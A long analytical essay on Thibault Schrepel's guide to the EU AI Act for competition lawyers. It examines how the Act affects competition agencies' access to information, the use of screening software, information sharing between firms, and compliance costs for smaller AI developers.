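# Thibault Schrepel's "Decoding the AI Act: A Critical Guide for Competition Experts"

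## The guide and the parts of the AI Act it reads

*Decoding the AI Act: A Critical Guide for Competition Experts* is a 2025 article in the *Journal of Competition Law and Economics* by Thibault Schrepel, a law professor at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam. It is about the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The Act sets the conditions on which companies may sell and use AI in the EU, mainly to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. Competition law, by contrast, is meant to stop firms from colluding or abusing their power over a market. Schrepel wrote for people who practise or study competition law, many of whom could reasonably have assumed that the AI Act did not concern them.

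According to VU Amsterdam's *dr. Thibault Schrepel, LLM*, Schrepel founded the Computational Antitrust project at Stanford University, which brings together more than 80 competition agencies. Computational antitrust means using software, including AI, to detect and analyse competition infringements. In late 2025 he won a €2 million European research grant to work out a legal regime for it between 2026 and 2031. So when he warns in the article that the AI Act will slow this field down, he knows the field from the inside and would like to see it grow. He learned about the Act partly by teaching the drafts to three successive years of AI students in Amsterdam, and he credits them with forcing him to get the technical details right.

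### The two theses

Schrepel gives two reasons why he thinks readers who have mastered the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU law for the largest online platforms, are wrong to feel adequately prepared.

"Decoding the AI Act" argues that the AI Act changes competition law. Competition agencies gain indirect access to information they could not easily demand before, because the authorities that enforce the AI Act must pass on what they find. The agencies also face new burdens when they use AI in their own investigations. Companies along an AI supply chain must show each other documents and records that might help them collude or help a dominant firm exploit its customers.

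Schrepel also argues that the Act changes competition by affecting how easily firms can enter the European market and grow there. He grants that a single set of rules keeps member states from each writing their own, but he expects compliance costs to burden small firms most and vague wording to discourage companies from entering. In his view, the rules for the most versatile AI models repeat these problems, and the Commission has little power to correct them without new legislation.

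The two theses need different kinds of evidence. A careful reading of the statutes can largely settle whether an agency has a new way to get information, but finding out whether small firms become less competitive requires data on costs, entry and market shares.

The first thesis also conflicts with what the EU intended. In its 2021 proposal, the Commission promised that the Act would apply without prejudice to EU competition law. Schrepel argues that a law can leave the competition rules formally untouched and still change what agencies know and what companies know about each other. De Cooman (2022) had already questioned the promise in *Without Any Prejudice?*, a talk in Amsterdam, where he asked how far the Act would let algorithmic regulation, in which algorithms make or inform official decisions, develop in competition law. Schrepel's contribution is wider, and he describes it as a merger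 of law and economics with law and technology.

He supports the second thesis by pointing to the Act's breadth. Article 2 covers companies that bring AI systems into the EU or use them there, and it reaches companies outside the EU when people inside it use the output. But this wide scope does not mean that the Act imposes duties on most systems. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* cite an estimate from the time of the proposal that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements. The estimate predates the boom in generative AI, but it suggests that any distortion of competition has to come from a minority of systems, together with the general-purpose models on which other products depend.

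### From working paper to journal article

The AI Act had not yet been adopted when the Network Law Review published Schrepel's *What competition experts should know about the AI Act* on 23 October 2023. The article introduced a working paper on the texts that existed by then. These were the Commission's proposal of April 2021 and, as European Sources Online records, the Council's position of December 2022 and the Parliament's position of June 2023. The negotiators reached a deal on 9 December, less than seven weeks after the article appeared.

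The working paper was therefore partly an attempt to influence the outcome. In the abstract of that early version of *Decoding the AI Act*, Schrepel addressed competition practitioners and promised to suggest ways to make the law friendlier to competition. The EU signed the Act on 13 June 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024, before the journal version appeared. In that version, Schrepel dropped his proposed reforms, keeping only some remarks on which of his ideas the legislators had ignored or nearly adopted.

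Schrepel's theses hardly changed. The 2025 version repeats the two reasons he gave in 2023 in nearly the same words, with "will have" changed to "has". Anyone quoting the guide should check which version they are quoting, because a complaint about the 2023 drafts of the Act may concern a sentence that never became law.

The journal version analyses the Act as published in the EU's Official Journal in July 2024, so it does not cover later changes. The AI Omnibus, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026.

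### Competition law in outline

Most EU competition law is based on two articles of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). Article 101 prohibits companies from restricting competition through agreements or looser forms of coordination. The standard example is a price-fixing cartel, but rivals may also break the rule just by exchanging commercially sensitive information that is likely to influence each other's strategy. The article exempts agreements whose benefits reach consumers and justify the restriction.

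Article 102 prohibits the abuse of a dominant position, not dominance itself. Schrepel gives the example of Amazon. In November 2020, the Commission formally objected to the company's use of non-public data about the independent sellers on its marketplace, with whom Amazon also competes.

The Commission and the national competition agencies enforce both articles, mostly after the conduct has taken place. An agency that suspects an infringement asks for relevant information and then has to make its case.

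The DMA's duties, by contrast, apply without anyone first proving dominance or harm. The law firm Hausfeld's *Regulating artificial intelligence* describes the DMA as a list of dos and don'ts for "gatekeepers", the companies that the Commission has designated because they run important platform services. A gatekeeper must, for instance, let users take their data elsewhere, and must not favour its own products over those of rivals. The DMA's list of platform services does not include AI as such, so commentators disagree about how far the DMA applies to it.

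The AI Act sorts companies differently from these regimes. Take a start-up with ten employees that sells software for scoring individuals' creditworthiness. The DMA does not apply to it. Article 102 becomes relevant only if the start-up comes to dominate its market, and Article 101 only if it coordinates with other companies. Yet the AI Act places its product in the most heavily regulated class of lawful AI because of what the software does. Much of Schrepel's second thesis rests on this mismatch between a firm's size and the extent of its duties.

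### The first pillar: sorting by use

Kaminski and Selbst (2026) explain in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* that the AI Act takes its structure from EU product safety law, which covers products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. This is why the Act uses some terms that competition lawyers rarely meet. A *provider* develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and a *deployer* uses it professionally. *Market surveillance authorities* check whether the systems on sale comply.

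Schrepel reads the Act as having two pillars. Under the first, duties depend mainly on what people use a system for, and the Commission distinguishes four categories.

The AI Act's highest risk tier covers prohibited practices, which Article 5 lists. For example, an employer may not use AI to detect the emotions of staff at work, except for medical or safety reasons.

A system can fall into the next category, high-risk, in two ways. Its use may be listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight sensitive areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. That list includes credit scoring of individuals but not the detection of financial fraud, as the leasing industry federation Leaseurope notes. Or the system may be a product that EU safety law already regulates, or a safety component of one, if that law requires an outside body to assess the product. AI in a medical device can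 qualify this way.

The provider of a high-risk system must meet several requirements before selling it. The Commission's examples include a risk management system, automatic logs, human oversight and data quality controls. The provider must also write instructions for deployers and enter the system in an EU database. A provider can claim an exemption for some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, but it must still document its reasoning and register the system.

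A third group of systems is subject only to transparency duties. A chatbot must make clear that people are talking to a machine, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that AI made it. The categories can overlap, since a high-risk system may also be a chatbot.

Everything else falls into the fourth category, where the Act imposes no duties and companies may sign up to voluntary codes. Schrepel gives the making of wooden spoons as an example of a harmless setting for AI.

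### The second pillar: sorting by capability

This scheme works when a system has a particular purpose, which a large language model does not. The Commission's 2021 proposal did not cover such models. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the legislators added a chapter on what they call general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can perform many distinct tasks and which developers can build into many other products.

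The Act distinguishes models from systems. A model is a component that becomes a system only once someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. Both pillars can therefore apply to a single product. If our start-up builds its credit-scoring tool on another company's language model, the maker of the model has duties under the second pillar and the start-up has duties under the first.

Schrepel calls the second pillar a "capacity-based approach" because the rules tighten as models become more capable. All GPAI providers must prepare technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. These duties are lighter for open-source models. Providers of models with *systemic risk* must also evaluate their models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and strengthen cybersecurity. The Act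 presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Schrepel lists GPT-4 among the models above that threshold.

"Capability" is a reasonable, if slightly generous, name for this test. The threshold measures the computation used to train a model, which is a proxy for what the model can do. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent.

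### What applies now

The EU planned from the start to phase the Act in, and the AI Omnibus extended the schedule. The Omnibus was originally part of a larger package that the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025. According to the law firm White & Case, in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, legislators separated it from the rest and rushed it through so that it would take effect before the main high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. It took effect six days before that date.

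In the preamble, the European Union blames late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities for a compliance burden "heavier than expected". This is at most a narrow concession to Schrepel, because the EU faults these delays but keeps most of the duties. Besides moving the dates, the AI Omnibus widened some relief for smaller firms and gave the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises GPAI models, new powers over certain AI systems.

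The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* sets out the resulting calendar:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of GPAI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement of the GPAI duties |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI that generates non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material |
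| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

The delay is sixteen months for the Annex III uses and a year for regulated products. Most of Schrepel's predictions concern these duties, including the cost of the documentation, the burden on start-ups, and the logs that might reveal a rival's strategy. No company has yet had to comply with them, so nobody can yet observe which companies struggle. Schrepel expected the problems he describes to materialize and the EU institutions to be able to study them, but for high-risk systems that study cannot begin before December 2027.

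Even then, the evidence will come in slowly. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties start is exempt until its design changes significantly, and selling one unit before then extends the exemption to later units of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company that launches in November 2027 can therefore avoid costs that a rival launching in January 2028 must pay. Schrepel's article does not discuss this competitive effect.

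There is a little more evidence on the GPAI rules. Providers have had duties since August 2025, although those with models already on sale by then have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission reports in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* that most providers of the most advanced models have signed its code of practice and are carrying it out. The Commission has only been able to enforce the duties since August 2026, which is too recent to show how the rules affect competition between providers.

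## What the AI Act changes for competition authorities and between companies

Schrepel gives three independent arguments for his first thesis, that the AI Act changes competition law. Some are much stronger than others.

### Information without suspicion

The first argument, about the information that reaches competition agencies, has three premises:

1. The authorities that enforce the AI Act can inspect companies that nobody suspects of breaking competition law.
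2. Those authorities must tell competition agencies what they find.
3. Competition agencies could not get the same information themselves unless they suspected an infringement.

Schrepel concludes that the Act indirectly lets competition agencies monitor all companies, whether or not there is any suspicion.

Market surveillance authorities have substantial powers of inspection, at least for high-risk systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 74*, an authority gets full access to a system's documentation and to the datasets used to train, validate and test it, as far as the authority needs them for its work. It can also get the source code, but only if it gives reasons, needs the code to assess compliance, and cannot settle the matter by testing and auditing. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou (2025), in *Market Surveillance and Control of AI Systems in the Union Market*, point out that the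 Act does not explain when access is "necessary". They also describe powers from general product safety law, such as unannounced inspections and buying products under a cover identity to reverse-engineer them.

Once a year, market surveillance authorities must send the Commission and the relevant national competition agencies any information "of potential interest" for applying the competition rules. That phrase is broad, but competition agencies cannot use this provision to request information. Schrepel notes that the legislators also dropped an earlier requirement to report "without delay", so a tip about a cartel could be a year old when it arrives.

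It is also unclear whether an inspector would notice a competition problem. Suppose the credit-scoring start-up sells its tool to five competing banks. The national financial supervisor would normally oversee the banks' use of it, and its staff would check for problems such as bias and inaccuracy. They might see that all five banks feed their planned loan terms into the same tool without thinking of competition law. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou complain that Article 74 doesn't detail how authorities should share information, so a competition specialist may never see the file.

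Some countries may avoid this problem. Mohrs and Zenner (2024), in *The AI Act*, note that member states may appoint competition agencies as AI supervisors. In September 2024 the Hungarian government resolved to create a supervisory body that would include representatives of the Hungarian Competition Authority. Schrepel mentions the plan only in a footnote, but such a body could do more for his argument than an annual report, because competition specialists would be present when the supervisors examined the evidence.

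The Act's confidentiality rules probably do not block the annual report, though a company might object that they do. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 78*, authorities must protect trade secrets, but the article does not affect their duties to exchange information, and the annual report is such a duty. Authorities may request only data that they strictly need for their work under the Act, so a supervisor may not demand a dataset just because a competition agency wants it. They must also delete data once they no longer need it for the original purpose, so the supervisor may already have deleted it by the time the agency reads the report.

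### What agencies could already get

The weakest premise is that, without the AI Act, competition agencies would need to suspect an infringement before requesting information. Schrepel starts from Regulation 1/2003, the main EU regulation on competition procedure. It lets the Commission request all the information it needs for its duties, but the Court of Justice requires it to give proper reasons. In *HeidelbergCement* (2016), the Court annulled a request to a cement maker because the Commission had described the suspected infringement too vaguely to show why it needed the answers. Schrepel infers that the Commission cannot demand a company's algorithm merely because it is investigating that company, and must explain why it needs the algorithm. This seems right for ordinary investigations, but the judgment is about giving reasons and does not exempt any type of information from requests.

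The same regulation offers another route, which Schrepel does not discuss. Under Article 17, the Commission can open an inquiry into a whole sector if, for example, rigid prices suggest that something is restricting competition there. It can then demand information from companies in the sector without suspecting any one of them. It opened its 2008 inquiry into pharmaceuticals with unannounced inspections.

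The contrast with the DMA is harder to defend. Schrepel, citing Articles 21 and 26, writes that the Commission can request data and algorithms under the DMA only if it suspects an infringement. But Article 21 allows such requests whenever the Commission needs the information for its duties under the DMA. One of those duties, under Article 26, is to monitor whether gatekeepers comply, and that article doesn't require suspicion. Article 20 expressly allows the Commission to use its investigative powers before it opens proceedings. The Commission could therefore already look at gatekeepers' algorithms before the AI Act, although the DMA generally restricts the use of what it finds to DMA purposes.

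A narrower version of Schrepel's argument remains. Competition agencies may receive leads they did not ask for, about companies outside the DMA and in sectors where nobody has opened an inquiry, and that is still new.

### The AI Office and the largest companies

The AI Omnibus then changed who collects the information. The amended Article 75 gives the AI Office exclusive competence over two groups of systems. The first is systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or one from the same corporate group, such as Google's Gemini assistant. National authorities keep some of these systems, including AI in regulated products and in critical infrastructure. The second is systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries. National authorities still supervise independent companies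 that only use any of these systems.

These rules cover many of the companies that competition agencies worry about most. The AI Office now inspects their systems, and under Article 75a(8) the information it collects "shall be used only for the purpose of this Regulation". Finding cartels is not a purpose of the AI Act, so on this reading competition agencies can still use the channel Schrepel describes for start-ups but not for the largest firms.

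A competition agency could reply that Article 74 imposes the reporting duty on market surveillance authorities, and that the AI Office has all of their "powers and responsibilities" according to the preamble of the Omnibus. It could add that the AI Act requires the annual report, so sending it could count as one of the Act's purposes. The restriction also covers only what the AI Office collects under Article 75a, so it does not literally apply to the serious incident reports that providers of high-risk systems send to the Office under Article 75.

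The company's lawyers would answer that Article 75a transfers only "powers", and that a preamble cannot create a duty that is missing from the articles. They could add that, according to another passage in the preamble, authorities may reuse information between the AI Act and the Digital Services Act only if the company agrees. If the legislators required consent even between those two laws, it would be strange to let authorities use the same information in an antitrust case without it. The lawyers seem to have the better argument, but the provision is too new for the courts to have settled the question.

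According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*, references to the AI Office in the Act are legally references to the Commission, which is also the EU's main competition enforcer. In a related 1992 case about Spanish banks, the Court of Justice held that national agencies could not use as evidence what the Commission had collected for its own proceedings, but could take it into account when deciding whether to open a case. If the courts followed that approach here, the AI Office's findings could still prompt an investigation, but competition officials would have to request the evidence again, with proper reasons.

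### When an agency's own software is high-risk

Schrepel's second argument is about computational antitrust. The AI Act treats certain uses of AI in law enforcement as high-risk, and it defines law enforcement in terms of criminal offences. Some member states make cartels a crime, while others, including Germany, criminalise only bid-rigging, where companies secretly agree who will win a tender. Schrepel concludes that competition agencies must meet the high-risk requirements when they use AI to detect criminal infringements, but not non-criminal ones. He expects this to discourage them from using AI against what is often the most harmful conduct.

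Competition agencies detect only about 15% of cartels, according to an estimate cited in De Cooman's *Artificial Intelligence & Detection of Anticompetitive Behaviours* (2023). Screening software could help them find more by searching data for patterns that collusion tends to leave, such as prices that vary unusually little or market shares that hardly move.

Germany's competition agency, the Bundeskartellamt, could use the same program to screen road-building bids for bid-rigging and building-material prices for price-fixing. Bid-rigging is a crime in Germany, while ordinary price-fixing is an administrative offence that the agency punishes with fines. On Schrepel's account, the program would therefore be high-risk only when it screens the bids.

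He is probably right about the prices, though one could argue that every cartel case is criminal, because the European Court of Human Rights treats competition fines as criminal when it applies the right to a fair trial. De Cooman, working from the draft AI Act, rejects this argument because the preamble excludes tools for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities from the high-risk law enforcement category, even though the court treats tax penalties as criminal too. The final Act keeps that exclusion. The Commission's screening tools should fall outside the category for a similar reason, since its fines are not criminal under Regulation 1/2003.

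For the bids, there must be a crime, and the Bundeskartellamt must also count as a law enforcement authority. Its status is debatable because it fines the companies that rig bids, while public prosecutors pursue the individuals. But the Act's definition includes bodies with public powers to detect criminal offences, and looking for rigged bids arguably qualifies.

The bigger obstacle is that screening must be one of the uses listed in Annex III. Schrepel relies on the entry for systems that evaluate the reliability of evidence in criminal investigations. But a screen usually runs before there is a case, and De Cooman stresses that it raises a red flag and proves nothing. The other law enforcement entries mostly concern individuals, such as the risk that someone will reoffend, whereas this program analyses companies' bids. The draft that De Cooman analysed included searching large datasets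 about people for unknown patterns, which was a little closer to screening, but the legislators removed that entry.

So the German bid screen is probably not high-risk, and Schrepel's conclusion is too broad. The screen could become high-risk if the agency used it to profile individual sales managers or to judge whether a whistle-blower's emails were reliable. His argument works better for courts, because Annex III separately lists AI that helps judicial authorities interpret facts and law, whether or not the case is criminal.

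Even without the AI Act, an agency using a high-risk tool may have to do some of the work the Act requires. An agency that wants to raid a company's offices needs reasonable grounds, and De Cooman argues that pointing to an AI system's output would not be an adequate explanation. To defend its software before a judge, the agency would need decent data, an account of how the program weighs different factors, and officials who can overrule it. The AI Act requires much the same for high-risk systems. De Cooman's main objection is that it makes no sense for a harmonising law to protect companies differently depending on whether their country calls the infringement a crime.

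### What companies must show each other

Schrepel's third argument is about information passing between companies. He argues that the Act makes companies record and share information about high-risk systems, that some of this information is commercially sensitive, and that companies could use it to collude or to exploit their trading partners.

Schrepel's best example is the logs that a provider's system generates automatically, which Article 19 requires the provider to keep. He says logs typically include timestamps, input data, decisions and connections to other software, and he argues that a provider could use them to work out its customers' strategies. He compares this to the Amazon case, which ended in December 2022 with binding commitments from the company and no finding of an infringement.

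The comparison with Amazon depends on whether the provider competes with its customers. Amazon competed with the sellers whose data it held, but our start-up does not lend money, so it gains little by knowing whom the banks lend to. The parallel would be close if one of the banks bought the start-up and kept selling the tool to the others. For collusion, the provider would have to go further and pass information from one customer to another, or let them see each other's logs, and Article 19 requires neither.

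The Act also requires less logging than Schrepel's list suggests. Article 12 covers events that help to identify risks and monitor how the system works, and Article 19 applies only to logs under the provider's control. A bank that runs the tool on its own servers may be the only one holding the logs. Many software companies would keep such logs even without the AI Act. Most pricing algorithms are not high-risk. One exception is AI that sets prices for individuals' life and health insurance, where Schrepel's concern about pricing strategies is probably most justified.

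Schrepel overstates what importers and distributors need to see. He says they will need sensitive information, such as training data and logs, to carry out their checks under Articles 23 and 24, but neither has to study the training data. An importer has to verify that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation, and a distributor has to check for the EU conformity marking, the declaration of conformity and the instructions.

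Article 25 is a more serious source of information flows. A company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own brand on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider must then help the new one, which may be a competitor. The AI Omnibus specifies what this help includes:

- technical documentation that is sufficient to assess compliance;
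- information about known limitations and failure modes;
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

The Omnibus also introduced fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching this duty. For smaller firms, the limit is the lower of the two.

This strengthens Schrepel's argument, since the duty is now more concrete and companies have more reason to comply. But the information mainly covers how a system works and where it fails. Although that could reveal trade secrets, it is less useful for fixing prices than a list of customers or planned discounts.

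The original provider owes no cooperation, however, if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. This exception does not seem to cover systems that were high-risk from the start. For other systems, it gives a provider an easy way to avoid sharing information with a rival, but a dominant company could also use it to keep others from building on its technology. Zapata Sevilla, in *General-Purpose AI Models as Essential Inputs in Downstream Markets*, makes a related point about large models: the AI Act's information duties help other companies integrate a model safely, but denying them access to it may still raise a competition problem.

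A company accused of sharing sensitive information might argue that the AI Act required it to do so for safety reasons. Schrepel thinks competition agencies will have to consider this defence. He cites 2023 guidelines in which the Commission treats some technical matters, including health and safety issues, as typically not commercially sensitive. But the Commission was referring to non-confidential matters relevant to a whole industry, and one company's logs hardly fit that description.

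Another defence looks more promising, because EU courts have long accepted that companies do not infringe the competition rules if legislation leaves them no choice. The cases mostly concern national laws, but the same reasoning should protect a provider that hands over exactly what Article 25 requires. It would not protect a provider that also shares its price list, or two companies that use the documents to coordinate. Schrepel suggests that the European Artificial Intelligence Board, where member states coordinate their work on the Act, could discuss whether to exempt such conduct. The Board can only advise, so competition agencies and courts would have to decide.

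### The Digital Markets Act and AI services

Schrepel analyses little of the DMA. Apart from the comparison of information powers, he mentions it mainly as one of several digital laws that the AI Act complements. He does not ask whether the DMA's duties extend to AI services.

The DMA applies to a fixed list of core platform services, as a European Commission expert group notes in a paper on AI, so AI comes under it mostly as part of another service. If Google adds AI answers to its search engine, its duties for the search engine can cover them. A stand-alone chatbot is harder to classify. It might qualify as a "virtual assistant", which is on the DMA's list, but the Commission would also have to designate the company as a gatekeeper for that service. In January 2026, the Commission opened proceedings on how Google should give rival AI services access to the Android features that Gemini uses,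 and on whether chatbot providers can receive Google's search data.

The DMA also covers the conduct that worries Schrepel in the Amazon case. A gatekeeper may not use the non-public data that business customers generate on its core platform services to compete with them. If a gatekeeper offered a high-risk AI system as part of such a service, the ban could also cover the system's logs. The bank that sells credit-scoring software to its rivals is not a gatekeeper, so a competition agency would have to prove that the bank had abused a dominant position or colluded with those rivals.

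## Compliance costs for high-risk systems and their effect on smaller developers

Schrepel's second thesis, that the AI Act changes competition, depends largely on the duties for high-risk systems. He argues that every provider of these systems must meet much the same requirements, whatever its size and however its system works. Much of the cost is fixed, so a small company pays more relative to its revenue. It then has less to spend on its product, or it stays out of the European market.

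Since these duties do not start until December 2027, the evidence so far consists of forecasts and of experience with an older law.

### Predictable systems and technology neutrality

The Commission wanted the Act to be technology-neutral, so that it would not favour one kind of AI over another, but Schrepel thinks it failed to achieve this. He considers deterministic systems, which always give the same output for the same input, safer and easier to control. He argues that if the Act treats them like unpredictable systems, it penalises companies that have already reduced the risk through design. He would have reserved the strictest duties for systems that are both non-deterministic and used in a high-risk area.

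If the start-up's credit-scoring model deducts forty points from everyone in a district where most people belong to one ethnic minority, it puts the same people at a disadvantage every time because it is deterministic. A model with some randomness might let a few of them through. Determinism does help an auditor, who can rerun an application with a different address and see the score rise by forty points. But somebody still has to do the audit, and the high-risk duties require that kind of work.

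The preamble to the European Union's AI Omnibus lists bias, poor accuracy, weak security, lack of transparency and unpredictable behaviour as risks of AI. Determinism mainly addresses the unpredictability. It is also easy to fake, because a developer can often make a program repeatable by fixing the random numbers it uses, without correcting its errors.

A better version of Schrepel's proposal would lighten the duties for systems simple enough for a person to inspect. Article 10(6) of the Act already does a little of this by applying the data quality rules only to testing data when a developer does not train a model on data. Some credit-scoring tools may fall outside the Act, which covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) mentions a planned expert workshop to help settle whether systems for assessing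 creditworthiness meet that definition.

Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche wrote *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (2025) for CERRE, a Brussels think tank, with support from members including Amazon and Microsoft. They distinguish three meanings of neutrality. A law may be called neutral if it treats technologies that do the same job alike, if it stays workable as technology changes, or if it does not steer innovation.

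In the first sense, the high-risk rules are neutral and Schrepel's proposal is not, since it would treat two credit-scoring tools differently based on how they work. Meyers and colleagues accept such differences if a technical feature is a reasonable proxy for risk, but the forty-point model suggests that determinism is a poor proxy. Schrepel's proposal fares better in the third sense, because companies have less reason to choose a careful design if it brings no relief from the rules, although a simple system should still be cheaper to test and document.

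### What the GDPR studies show

Schrepel's argument about company size is stronger. He compares the AI Act to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, since both apply mostly the same rules to companies of all sizes. He contrasts them with the Digital Services Act, which adds duties as a platform gains users.

The numbers Schrepel quotes come from Demirer and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*. They used records from a large cloud provider to compare EU firms with similar US firms before and after the GDPR. Two years after the law took effect, the EU firms stored on average 26% less data than the US firms and did about 15% less computation. They then modelled how firms use data and concluded that this behaviour fits a rise of about 20% in the cost of storing it. The 20% is therefore an estimate inferred from firms' behaviour rather than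 from their recorded costs.

These averages suggest that the GDPR was expensive, but not that it favoured large companies. If it had raised every firm's costs by the same proportion, small firms might have kept their relative position. Schrepel cites three other studies on the competitive effects but doesn't give their results.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the outside technology suppliers used by more than 27,000 websites. A week after the GDPR began to apply, the websites used 15% fewer suppliers, and concentration among the suppliers had risen by 17% because websites were more likely to drop the small ones. Both effects had faded by the end of 2018, except in advertising.

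Janssen and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store. They attributed the exit of about a third of the apps to the GDPR and found that the entry of new apps fell by half. These findings are evidence about entry, and only indirect evidence about the role of developer size.

The most direct evidence is in *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* by Chen and colleagues (2022). They estimate that the GDPR cut the profits of exposed companies by 8% on average. The fall was almost twice as large for small technology companies, while large ones were relatively unaffected.

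The GDPR affects nearly every business that keeps customer data, whereas Meyers (2025), in *Better Regulation and the EU’s Artificial Intelligence Act*, sees serious barriers to entry under the AI Act only for the minority of AI systems that are high-risk. The EU is therefore unlikely to lose a third of its AI products. Within the high-risk markets, however, the effect could be as strong as the GDPR's, because a provider has to do much of the compliance work before its first sale.

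Customers also seem to be behaving as the websites did in 2018. Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025), in *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*, report on 15 interviews with companies and civil society organisations, followed by a workshop. Interviewees said that clients were increasingly turning to large providers because they assumed those providers' products were more compliant. These are impressions from a small sample rather than market-share data, but a start-up could lose business this way even if compliance cost it nothing.

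### Technical documentation

Schrepel's main example of an uneven cost is Article 11. Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must write technical documentation showing how the system meets the Act's requirements, and must keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the required contents, which include how the system interacts with other software and hardware, how the provider developed it, and how the provider used or changed any models or tools from other companies.

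Schrepel concludes that a provider needs both technical and legal experts to write the documentation. His argument for legal experts rests partly on a mistaken claim that Articles 11, 12 and 13 of the AI Act require the documentation to cover freedom of expression, freedom of assembly, and freedom of the arts and sciences. Those rights are in Articles 11 to 13 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, while the same articles of the AI Act deal with documentation, logs and instructions for deployers. A lending start-up therefore does not have to cover freedom of assembly in its documentation. It may still want a lawyer, because its risk management has to cover risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination in lending.

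Schrepel also points out that Microsoft needed nearly 800 employees and a decade to document how other companies' servers could communicate with Windows. That was a remedy in an antitrust case, so Microsoft had to describe the protocols of an enormous product well enough for rivals to build on them. The start-up only has to let an authority check one tool, and can take notes while building it. It is also unclear how much of their time the Microsoft employees spent on the task. If anything, the example suggests that the work of documentation grows with the size of the product, which would make it less of a burden for small firms than Schrepel assumes.

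Schrepel has better support from the online bank N26, which told Hacker and colleagues that the Act's conformity assessment overlaps by about 90% with risk management rules that German banks already follow. A bank that builds its own scoring tool would then have most of the work done already, while a start-up from outside the industry would have to do all of it.

### Estimates of the cost

Most of the available estimates come from organisations with a position on the Act. In its 2021 impact assessment, the Commission estimated that documenting a high-risk system and providing information about it would cost around €8,000. For all providers together, it estimated a maximum of €100 million to €500 million a year, plus about €100 million for verification.

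The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposal, estimated that compliance would cost a small firm with one high-risk system up to €400,000. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) still repeats that figure, along with an estimate that the Act adds up to 17% to development costs. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), the think tank included the cost of setting up a quality management system, a company's written procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products. The Commission left out this cost because it believed most AI companies already had such a system.

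Each assumption is probably right for some companies. An established maker of medical devices will have such a system, while a start-up with ten employees may not. This difference supports Schrepel's argument, because the same duty could cost the device maker very little and the start-up several hundred thousand euros.

Later estimates focus on technical standards. For *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 organisations that develop AI, including the French model developer Mistral. OECD's *Making digital regulation work* puts the cost of complying through standards at €200,000 a year or more for smaller firms. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* gives a figure of €300,000 a year, including more than €200,000 for certification, which it attributes to a German AI Association study. But biometric systems are the only ones in Annex III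 that may currently need an outside assessment under the Act. The credit-scoring start-up can assess its own system, so it could avoid much of that expense unless its customers insist on a certificate.

The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) projects savings of up to €5 billion by 2029 from a whole package of changes to EU digital law, for businesses of every size. In its statement on the Omnibus, the German AI Association (2026) also claims too much for this figure, saying it shows how large the problem is for smaller companies.

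The Commission's own estimate for one part of the AI Act relief is tiny by comparison. It expected simpler documentation to save small mid-cap enterprises (SMCs) about €2,000 per system, or €2.5 million in total. Even this total looks too high. The Commission starts with 38,000 SMCs and assumes that 41% use AI, that a third of those develop it, and that the Act's requirements affect a tenth of the developers. That makes about 520 companies and €1 million in savings, but the paper gives 1,250 companies, which is roughly the result if the 41% is left out.

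The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) calls the Commission's savings estimates simplistic and one-sided. The critics' estimates deserve similar caution, and none of these figures measures what small and large providers actually pay.

### Vague terms

Schrepel thinks vague wording will also keep companies out of the market. Article 5 prohibits AI that manipulates people if it materially distorts their behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. He fears this could cover parts of AI-based advertising. That seems unlikely for most advertisements, since an authority would have to prove significant harm, which Schrepel expects to be difficult. The risk is greater for a company that targets people with gambling problems.

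Schrepel also asks how long a delay must be before police use of facial recognition in public is no longer "real-time", and so no longer generally prohibited. Under the Act, short delays still count as real-time. A one-second delay is clearly too short to escape the ban, but he considers twenty seconds debatable.

Article 10 shows why legislators sometimes choose vague words. The Commission first proposed that data for high-risk systems be "free of errors", which was clear but impossible to achieve. The final text requires data to be sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete. Schrepel considers this an improvement but expects litigation. If only 2% of the borrowers in the start-up's data are under 25, whether the data is sufficiently representative depends on whom the banks lend to, and no fixed percentage would suit every product.

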